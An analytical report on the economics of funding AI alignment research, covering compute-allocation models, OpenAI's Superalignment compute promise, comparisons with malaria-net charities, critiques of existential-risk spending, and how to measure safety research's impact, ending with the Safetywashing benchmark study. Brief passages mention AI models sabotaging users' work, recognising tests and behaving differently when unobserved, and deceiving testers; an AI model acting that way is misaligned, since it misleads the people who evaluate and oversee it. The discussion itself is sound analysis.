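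A second economic model produced a similarly large number. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated what share of society's consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to make the benefits of AI certain. They found that it was at least 10%, even using the very low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. They concluded that underinvestment in safety and alignment research is "colossal".

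That conclusion doesn't follow from the 10%, because the planner in the model is paying for guaranteed safety, which nobody knows how to provide. A patient might give up a tenth of their income for a guaranteed cure and still refuse to fund a laboratory that will probably never find one. The result shows how much a solution would be worth, but the value of more research also depends on how likely it is to produce one.

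Both models may also overstate the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would harm humans. The paper examines whether such a system might instead have reasons to help them. If it often would have such reasons, the 1% or 10% used in these calculations is too high for the part of the risk that comes from misalignment.

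### Taking compute from customers or from research

Jones treats spending on safety as a cut in consumption. Inside an AI company, more compute for safety has to come from another use of the same chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a company that can take this compute from either its customers or capability research. The model starts with 50% of compute going to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research.

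The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. This period lasts 18 months if nothing changes, and people may permanently lose control of AI during it. The danger grows as the AI becomes more capable, and safety research lowers all later danger. A regulator divides the compute to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, with a limit on how much service customers lose and a maximum delay of 12 months.

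Gan assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 75% with the starting allocation. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan warns that it isn't an estimate. If customers give up services worth about two months of the period's average, safety research can have 14.8% of the compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger from every later system. If the chance starts at 25% instead, doing more of the work early lowers it to 14%.

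These results support the idea that early spending is worth more, but they depend on how productive safety research is. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, again following the worked example. Returns in the model also diminish quickly, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute.

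A spending ratio has some importance in Gan's model, but only because Gan assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute. Under that assumption, a company that doubled its total compute and kept the share at 5% would learn no faster. If learning depended on the amount of compute instead, the company would learn faster even with the same ratio.

Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each more capable system arrives. At the allocation Gan examines, that extra time makes taking compute from capability research 25% more effective at reducing danger than taking the same amount from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it finishes. If customers could use all of that compute at once, the delay is a large loss to them, and the extra compute for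 safety should come from them. If they could use none of it, the loss is smaller, and capability research should give up some compute as well.

If capability research uses more than 64% of the company's compute, the compute for safety should come from research, however much of the released compute customers could use. This is because losing one percentage point of the company's compute slows a large research programme less than a small one. The loss delays the end of the period by about 0.09 months when research has 65% of the compute, compared with 0.11 months when it has 50%. If research uses less than 42%, the compute for safety should come from customers, even if they could use none of the released compute.

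Real companies seem to fall on both sides of the 64% line. OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to estimates Gan collects. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 62% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. But those figures include free users and the company's internal use, so its research share could be below 64%.

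The 64% also depends on how much customers value extra service. If that value falls off faster than Gan assumes, capability research should give up compute even at a 50% share. He describes that assumption as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. The model also includes only one company and represents competitors with a 12-month limit, so it can't show how a rival would respond if one company slowed its research.

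### Fixed shares for safety

One percentage point of the four companies' planned capital spending is $7.25 billion, about four times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A modest shift in company budgets could therefore provide more money than all those donors combined. Gan reports that Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic's 6% were typical, companies would have to multiply their safety share more than fivefold to reach that, although "ethical use" covers work that the 6% may leave out.

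Gan's equations give a rough idea of the delay this would cause. Capability and safety research together start with 55% of the company's compute, so a third of that is about 18%. If all the extra compute came from capability research, the period would last just under 20 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the company's total compute keeps doubling every six months, and because cutting capability research's compute by a quarter slows that research by less than a quarter. A company in a close race might still refuse to accept a two-month delay.

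OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, and aimed to solve the core technical challenges in that time. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute.

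The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was certain to acquire much more. If its compute doubled every six months, the pace in Gan's model, that fifth would be 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two.

Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team had never received close to 20%. About six people familiar with its work told him that managers routinely refused its requests for more computing power than its quarterly budgets allowed, and one said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

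OpenAI had also never told the team how to calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. When Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports part of their account.

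OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and describing an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories for making future models safe. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer such testing, since it helps with the products they are about to sell.

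The company gave a more direct answer that summer, after five senators asked about its safety policies. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would continue to uphold its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote in a post that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's article of the same title.

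The original announcement partly supports Altman. In it, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, and it never promised all of the compute to the Superalignment team. But OpenAI did promise the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described its work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as additional. If all safety work counts toward the promise, OpenAI can include much of what it would have done anyway.

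Kahn's sources knew about one team, so their account can't show whether OpenAI met this broader version of the promise. The original four years also run until July 2027. Outsiders would struggle to check any fixed share, even one that was clearly defined. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research.

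## What else the money could have paid for

A grant for alignment research is justified only if it does more good than anything else the same money could have paid for. Even if AI safety deserves a larger share of AI budgets, it could still be a poor use of a philanthropist's money. Critics usually compare it with one of three alternatives: saving lives in poor countries, reducing the harm that AI systems already do, or campaigning for laws that would make AI companies more careful.

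If Coefficient Giving had turned down Resolution, the $160 million might have paid for malaria nets, but it might also have stayed invested or gone to another AI group. A critic of the donor's judgement can fairly compare the grant with the best option available, but anyone who claims that people died because of the grant also has to show that the donor would otherwise have chosen that option.

### Malaria nets and the break-even sum

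Donations are usually measured against the cost of saving a life through the charities GiveWell recommends. GiveWell (2021), on a page it updates every year, puts the average between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets. A net costs about $6, but most children who receive one would have survived without it, so a charity has to hand out roughly 900 nets for each death it prevents.

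GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* implies a similar figure. GiveWell directed $427 million that year and expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives, which works out at just under $5,000 per life. The grants meant chiefly to prevent deaths probably cost less per life than that, because GiveWell counted lives saved only for those grants, while the $427 million also includes work with other main aims, such as raising incomes.

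At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If Δ is the amount by which $1 billion of alignment research lowers the chance of human extinction, the research and the health programmes save the same expected number of living people when:

Δ × 8.2 billion = 200,000

That makes Δ equal to 0.000024, or 0.0024 percentage points. The research would match the health programmes if it cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9976%.

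Whether that is a lot to expect depends on how large the risk is. If AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, the research has to remove about one part in 2,000 of that risk. At 1%, it has to remove about one part in 400. At 0.01%, it has to remove almost a quarter, which is a lot to expect from one year of grants.

Some of the inputs are debatable, but they don't change the break-even point much. The children saved by GiveWell's charities are mostly under five. If each lives another 60 years and the average person alive today has 45 years left, counting years of life instead of lives raises the break-even point to about 0.0033 points. The risk of extinction also lowers the value of saving a child, since the child might die in the catastrophe, but a 10% risk lowers it by at most 10%.

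The next billion would also save fewer people than the last one did. In its 2026 post *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, GiveWell said it had lowered the minimum return it accepts from eight times its benchmark to six. It expects this change to add only about $90 million in grants this year, so spending an extra billion would probably take several years or require a much lower minimum. If that billion did three-quarters as much good per dollar as the average grant, it would save 150,000 lives and the break-even point would fall to 0.0018 points.

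Alignment spending has to save far more lives to match bed nets than to meet the standard most governments use. American agencies value a life at $10 million, a figure Jones adopted for his estimates, so by their standard $1 billion is well spent if it saves 100 people. To match nets at GiveWell's estimate of about $5,000 per life saved, it would have to save 200,000. An alignment programme could therefore be an excellent purchase for the UK government, whose realistic alternative is other domestic spending, but a mistake for a foundation that could have bought nets.

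### Counting people not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If the population stayed near its present size and people lived about 80 years, roughly 10 billion people would be born each century. If these future people are counted, the break-even point depends on how long humanity would otherwise last.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Cut in risk that matches $1B of health grants |
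|---|---|---|
| people alive now | 8.2 billion | 0.0024 points |
| future people too, with a 20% risk of extinction every century | 50 billion | 0.0004 points |
| future people too, with a 0.1% risk every century | 10 trillion | 0.000002 points |
| future people too, for a million years with no further risk | 100 trillion | 0.0000002 points |

In the last row, almost any research programme that does some good on balance beats malaria nets. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised the arithmetic behind such conclusions. His *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts from a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. Humanity then lasts 1/r centuries on average, or about five centuries if the risk is 20%.

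Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r, and survival is worth 1/r centuries, so the expected gain is:

f × r × 1/r = f centuries

In Thorstad's model, removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth one century of human life, whatever the size of the risk. A greater risk means there is more danger to remove but also a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel. People who think the world is very dangerous tend to assume instead that the danger makes reducing it more valuable.

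The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. On this view, humanity is in an unusually risky period and may become much safer if it survives the arrival of advanced AI, perhaps because well-aligned AI would help prevent other disasters. Its future would then be long, and the lower rows of the table would apply. Thorstad accepts that this would make the argument work, but he doubts anyone has good grounds to expect the risk to fall so far and stay there. Even if the risk fell from 20% to 1% a century, humanity would last only about 100 more centuries on average.

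Another of his papers, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, criticises calculations that treat a small change in humanity's long-run chance of survival as a small achievement. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in five billion. Raising it to one in a million would require holding the risk to about 13% in every one of those hundred centuries, which a grant made in 2026 can't do. He also objects to the assumption that the population will stay large, when many countries already have birth rates below replacement level.

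Thorstad's arguments weaken the claim that trillions of lives depend on this year's grants. They don't affect the first row of the table, which counts only people alive today. Even in his pessimistic case, the required reduction in risk is one-sixth as large as when only living people are counted. A donor who accepts all his arguments still has to decide whether $1 billion of research can lower the risk by a few ten-thousandths of a percentage point.

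### Tiny chances and huge stakes

Nobody can measure a change that small. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for malaria nets as exceptionally strong, based on many good studies. Alignment research has no comparable trials, because the danger it addresses has not yet occurred and there is no second world to compare with ours. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no past cases or tested theory to base them on.

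Health estimates contain guesswork too. GiveWell (2017) warns that its models rely in places on thin data and subjective judgements. It also reports that in 2011 its staff found errors that had made a published estimate wrong by a factor of about 100. The staff could find those errors because there were data and calculations to check, but a funder whose guess about an alignment grant was 100 times too high might never find out.

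Defenders of alignment spending answer that donors who refuse to estimate its effect are still relying on a guess. A donor who chooses nets is acting as if $1 billion of research would lower the risk by less than 0.0024 points. This is a fair reply to anyone who says the effect is unknowable and therefore zero. It is less effective against Karnofsky's 2011 argument, made while he was at GiveWell, that donors should discount a high estimate more when the evidence for it is weaker.

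The discount can be severe. Suppose most good programmes fall within a factor of two of nets, and someone estimates that an alignment grant is 1,000 times as good as nets, with an error that could easily be a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The standard statistical method for combining that estimate with the range gives a best guess that the grant is only 7% better than nets. If most good programmes instead fall within a factor of ten of nets, the best guess is that the grant is twice as good. Karnofsky's later case for hits-based giving, which relies on a few enormous successes, implies the wider range. So a good part of the disagreement between people who give to nets and people who give to alignment may come from how much they think charitable projects vary, and very little from anything about AI.

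A separate objection is that multiplying tiny chances by huge stakes can justify almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with an unarmed mugger who asks a man for his wallet in exchange for an enormous reward the next day. Even if the man thinks the mugger is very unlikely to keep his promise, the mugger can always name a reward so large that, multiplied by its probability, it seems to outweigh the loss of the wallet. An appeal to 100 trillion future lives, with a two-in-a-billion chance of making the difference, uses the same reasoning.

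If the calculation counts only people alive today, the break-even chance is about one in 41,000. That is roughly a fifth of an American's chance of dying on the road in a given year, and people wear seat belts and pay for airbags because of odds like those. But the road risk is known from tens of thousands of deaths a year, while one in 41,000 is only the chance the research would need to reach to break even.

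By 2026, defenders had a new argument: their forecasting record. A journalist who had gone to an effective altruism conference in 2015 came away worried that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. In 2026, while working at Coefficient Giving, he wrote that he had been plainly wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would have been preparing for it. They weren't, and the small group he had doubted foresaw AI's progress much better than they did. He wrote that he now gave the group's stranger predictions more weight, though he still doubted many of them and pointed to an earlier set of futurists whose forecasts had turned out badly.

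His argument undercuts one reason for dismissing the subject in 2015. But the break-even calculation depends on three claims: that AI becomes very powerful, that it might then kill everyone, and that grants make this less likely. The forecasts were right about the first. Someone can predict very well how fast a technology will improve without knowing how to make it safe, and one sceptic who replied to him accepted the forecasts but doubted that the grants had changed much.

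The calculation also counts only reductions in risk. Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by speeding up AI. The expected reduction is 0.0005 points, about a fifth of the reduction needed to match the nets.

### Splitting the budget

A funder that took the table literally would have to pick a row, and that choice would determine how it spent its money. Averaging the rows doesn't help much, because a view the funder thinks is almost certainly wrong can still determine the whole budget. For example, a donor who gives 99% weight to the view that only living people count and 1% to the last row would still estimate that about a trillion lives were at stake, over 100 times the living population.

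Coefficient Giving avoids this by splitting its budget between sets of values, a policy it calls worldview diversification. The policy keeps health spending from losing out to causes with very large estimated benefits, but without a single scale the organisation can't tell whether moving money between bed nets and alignment research would do more good.

Coefficient Giving's largest health commitment funds GiveWell's recommendations. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for 2026, noting that the assets of Good Ventures had grown by roughly half since the end of 2023 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). On 23 July 2026 it raised the sum to $1 billion. One grant it describes provides $6.3 million to give an antibiotic to infants in Burkina Faso, following a large trial in which mass treatment cut child deaths by roughly 14%.

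*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the increase as preparation for future funding rather than as a decision to move money back from AI toward the poor. Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors, so it wants to fund good projects now and give charities time to grow. It describes the sum as a one-off surge and warns that the future money depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive.

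Worldview diversification was a minor reason, and the organisation's leaders disagree about it. Berger sees GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants as a modestly valuable way to diversify health spending, since many of Coefficient's own health grants are gambles on policy or science. His colleague Otis Reid thinks the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits already accounts for that. Coefficient makes such comparisons within its health budget. It now accepts projects that save a year of healthy life for $100, up from $50, and tries to keep the last dollar it spends about as useful as GiveWell's.

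Faster progress in AI was another reason to spend on health sooner, for example on bed nets for children who need them now. Coefficient Giving expects that advanced AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid later.

Coefficient therefore committed at least $1 billion to each cause in 2026, and it can reasonably say that its AI grants didn't come out of a shrinking health budget. The grants still had an opportunity cost, because GiveWell says needs far exceed its resources, and more than four million young children die in poorer countries every year. The AI money could have helped some of them, although probably not all of it could have been used in one year. Coefficient is unsure how much more money global health can use. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) named a shortage of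 concrete plans and of leaders ready to carry them out as a likely obstacle.

### The harm AI does already

Some critics would still spend the money on AI work, but on work that helps people whom AI systems have already hurt. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's research on AI ethics and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in Wired in 2022 that effective altruist donors were steering the field toward imaginary superintelligence. She and the philosopher Émile Torres, who once supported longtermism, developed this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024).

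Gebru and Torres argue that the people racing to build human-level AI and the people warning that it could kill everyone belong to the same set of movements and draw on the same wealthy backers. Both treat the arrival of such systems as the most important event in history. Gebru and Torres think that harms to less powerful people, such as biased decisions, badly paid data work and the use of artists' work without consent, get too little attention. They want developers to build narrower systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test properly.

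*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the monitoring group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI company executives have used warnings of catastrophe to fight regulation. Tobacco companies fought it by claiming that the evidence of harm was too weak. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies found a better method, which was to talk about a catastrophe so large that present harms looked trivial and only the companies seemed able to prevent it. He points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. Official documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 had listed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of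 the EU's AI Act.

These arguments mix a claim about money with a claim about attention, which need different evidence. Alignment grants took money from work on present harms only if the same donors or agencies would otherwise have funded that work. The largest alignment donors came from effective altruism, where alignment competed for money mostly with global health. Work on present harms has its own funders. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to making AI serve the public. That is about $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the eleven safety funders gave in 2025. The critics are right that the sums are unequal, but this doesn't show that funding for one reduced funding for the other.

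The claim about money is most plausible for government, because an agency has a fixed budget and staff. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, choosing to leave some present harms to others. But ministers explained this as a turn toward national security and crime, so it is weak evidence that worry about extinction was the cause.

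Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about attention more directly in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

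Reading catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms. If the critics were right about individuals, that concern should have fallen. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

Reading a few headlines in a survey is much weaker exposure than years of news coverage. The experiments also asked about concern, which people can have more of without giving anything up, whereas officials' time and room on the legislative agenda are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing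 AI can obscure documented harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assessed the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument's premises include that such talk has shifted attention and political effort toward the future, and that this shift would draw effort away from present harms. The paper found the conclusion largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not fallen as talk of extinction grew, and in some cases had risen. A critic could answer that it would have risen faster otherwise, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

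Kayser-Bril's timeline has the same weakness. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and would have changed what politicians said about AI whatever the executives did. The EU also kept rules against discriminatory uses in the AI Act, which it passed in 2024. And his argument is about what executives said to politicians, so it would be just as strong if nobody had paid for alignment research.

In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that nobody has to choose between near and distant risks, and that people who manage risks should consider both together. This is a good answer about attention, since the Zurich experiments suggest that people can worry about both, but it doesn't work for money, because a dollar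 spent on one kind of risk can't also be spent on the other.

### Research or political campaigns

Other critics accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic but complain that funders have paid too many people to write about the danger. The executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, made this case in a series of posts in 2025. He argued that AI companies take risks because competition rewards them for it, and that research will not change this until governments change the rules. He also said researchers had already produced more policy ideas than anyone was promoting, and listed eleven that nobody had turned into detailed legislation or pressed on lawmakers.

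To show the imbalance, he counted people working on AI policy in the United States from public websites and professional profiles. He found about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers, because policy research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, and a small group of advocates can use only so much help. Even when he counted some of the researchers' work as advocacy, the ratio stayed close to three to one.

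These figures exclude technical alignment researchers. They support moving money from policy papers to lobbying, but moving it from alignment research to lobbying requires a further argument that alignment research won't succeed in time, or that companies won't use its results unless a law makes them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached a similar view when it turned from alignment theory to political work.

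He suspected that funders preferred research because so many of their staff had been researchers. Among grantmakers at the five main funders, he counted the equivalent of 5 political experts and 19 researchers. A person with several years of political work counted as one political expert, a borderline case as half, and someone with about a year's experience as 15%.

Only one person on his list was definitely a political expert and five were borderline, so the ratio depends heavily on how those five are counted. There are about two researchers for each political expert if all five count as experts, and more than eight if they all count as researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, but staff backgrounds alone can't show that the hiring was a bad choice, because people who believed for good reasons that research was the best use of the money would also have hired researchers.

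He had a stake in the argument too, because most of the large safety funders had declined to support his group and it was about to lose its staff, though that doesn't make his count wrong. He also made the credible point that funders had never told him what results they expected, such as how many meetings with officials or changes to bills, so neither side could show whether his group had been worth the money.

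Funders also have reasons unrelated to their own careers to favour research over advocacy. American tax law heavily penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, so political donors have to use other kinds of organisation. Laws can also require only precautions that somebody has invented. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims, requiring companies to check will achieve little. An advocate could reply that some laws, such as a limit on the size of the models companies may train, don't need the science and would give researchers more time.

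By the autumn of 2026, political money was no longer scarce. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a contest between super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, less than a fifth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution, and it reported no new donations in the latest quarter. Safety groups were still adding money. Public First, which is backed by Anthropic, put in $3 million to help Scott Wiener, a longtime supporter of AI safety laws, run for Congress.

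Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat one congressional candidate, Alex Bores of New York. He lost, but the winner later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin conclude that voters want regulation and that no amount of PAC money can overcome that. If they are right, donors who oppose regulation can't buy the result they want, and the safety groups may be paying for one that public opinion and the rogue AI incidents of the past few months would have brought about anyway.

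More political money could also make things worse. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned in 2026 that employees of AI companies were about to become rich and might give large sums to a handful of groups with similar tactics. Heavy, visible spending provokes opponents and makes politicians suspicious. Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that industry spending had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI at all.

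Leicht's main example is a draft bill from two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and given more support to the government's AI testing centre, in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the bill because of the override, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht fears that other politicians will learn to avoid such compromises. He admits that he liked the bill and that it was unlikely to pass anyway, so the harm he describes is mostly a guess about what politicians will do.

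If the guess is right, an extra $100 million for a few well-known political groups could strengthen the opposition to the laws they want. An extra million malaria nets, by contrast, will do less good than the first million but won't make malaria worse. Leicht would rather donors build new organisations first, with different tactics and links to both parties. Until those exist, a donor who moved $1 billion from alignment research into politics would have few good places to put it.

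## How anyone could tell that research has reduced risk

Alignment research has no trials like those that tested malaria nets, so anyone judging a grant has to trace its effects through several steps: the money pays researchers, they publish a method, an AI company adopts it, the company's models behave better, and a catastrophe becomes less likely. There is plenty of evidence about the early steps but almost none about the last.

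Outputs are what a grant directly produces, such as papers. Outcomes are the changes that follow, such as better-behaved models. Counterfactual impact is the part of those changes that would not have happened without the money.

A hypothetical donor gives $2 million to a research group, which publishes eight papers. One describes a way to train models not to sabotage their users' work. A company uses the method, and the share of test tasks in which its model attempts sabotage falls from 4% to 1%. The papers are outputs, and the drop of three percentage points is an outcome. Without the grant, the company's own team would have cut the rate to 1.5% by the same date, so the grant's counterfactual impact is half a percentage point, a sixth of the outcome.

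A donor still has to estimate how much a half-point drop in the sabotage rate on a test, from 1.5% to 1%, reduces the risk of a disaster. Suppose that sabotage by AI would have a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction if the rate stayed at 1.5%, and that this chance falls in proportion to the rate. Cutting the rate by a third would then remove about 0.033 percentage points of risk, provided the method still works on the far more capable systems that could cause extinction. To match malaria nets at $5,000 per life saved, the grant has to remove only 0.0000048 percentage points, which it does on average if the method has a one-in-7,000 chance of working on those systems. If the chance of extinction from sabotage is 0.0001% instead, the method needs a one-in-seven chance of working. The donor can look up the 1% and ask the company about the 1.5%, but whether the grant matches malaria nets depends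 mostly on the chance of extinction and the chance that the method will work on those systems, and nobody can measure either.

### Evidence for each step

Outsiders can usually confirm that a grant produced research, because many funders publish their grants and researchers publish their papers. They can also see which topics a funder favours. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by type and found that technical safety grants, excluding those for testing and benchmarks, fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. A tally like this can't show whether the research was any good.

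Adoption is harder to trace, but companies publish some of the tests and methods they use. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* names the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, as a grantee. The center and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, produced a test of whether a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI used the test on GPT-5 and treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. But OpenAI ran several other biological tests and might have reached the same decision without this one. The test also concerns people misusing a model, which is a different problem from a model pursuing the wrong goal.

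A company can test whether a method changes behaviour by training two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and comparing them. Outsiders seldom have the access or the computing power to do this. They mostly compare finished models on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These models differ in size, training data and much else, so a better score may have nothing to do with the method.

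A model can also score better on a safety benchmark without causing less harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make them. Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of requests for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common in a sample of real conversations. By the formula, the model would give an unwanted answer about self-harm once in roughly 90,000 queries and an unwanted sexual answer once in roughly 110. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content,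 which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) The frequency of these requests can be measured because people make them every day, but no such data exist on how often a future AI system will have the chance to seize power.

### A disaster that has not happened

ChatGPT appeared almost four years ago. If the risk of an AI catastrophe had been a steady 1% a year since then, the chance of getting through four years without one would be 96%. If research had halved the risk, it would be 98%. The world's survival so far is therefore almost as likely if the research did nothing as if it halved the risk.

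Researchers can count smaller failures, including the rogue AI incidents of 2026. But the number of incidents also depends on how many AI agents companies run and how closely anyone watches them, so it could rise even if each agent became safer.

Success on current models may not carry over to more capable ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.5 and found it safer than its predecessors, but also noted some "evaluation awareness", a tendency to recognise tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently when it doesn't recognise one. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so a training method could appear to improve behaviour when it has only taught the model to spot them.

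Defenders can reply that capabilities have grown through many generations of models, and that researchers can retest a method on each one. A method that has worked on five generations deserves more trust than one that has worked on a single model. How much more depends on whether dangerous systems will resemble their predecessors. If models become able to deceive their testers only in the final, dangerous generation, a method's earlier successes are poor evidence that it will work on that generation.

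A grant may also pay for work that a company would have done anyway. An evaluator can check whether the company already had staff on the problem, or whether another group published something similar within months. Often the grant probably made a method available sooner. If the method would have appeared a year later without the grant, the extra year matters only if a dangerous system arrives during it. If the chance of that is 10%, the grant deserves about a tenth of the credit it would get for a method nobody else would have found.

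### The "Safetywashing" study

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how easily benchmarks allow this. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever a company trains a larger model, a rising score is weak evidence that safety research achieved anything.

Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests, so they used it as each model's capabilities score.

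Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

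| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions, used for the same purpose as QuALITY | 78% |
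| Discrim-Eval | treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting human-written tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

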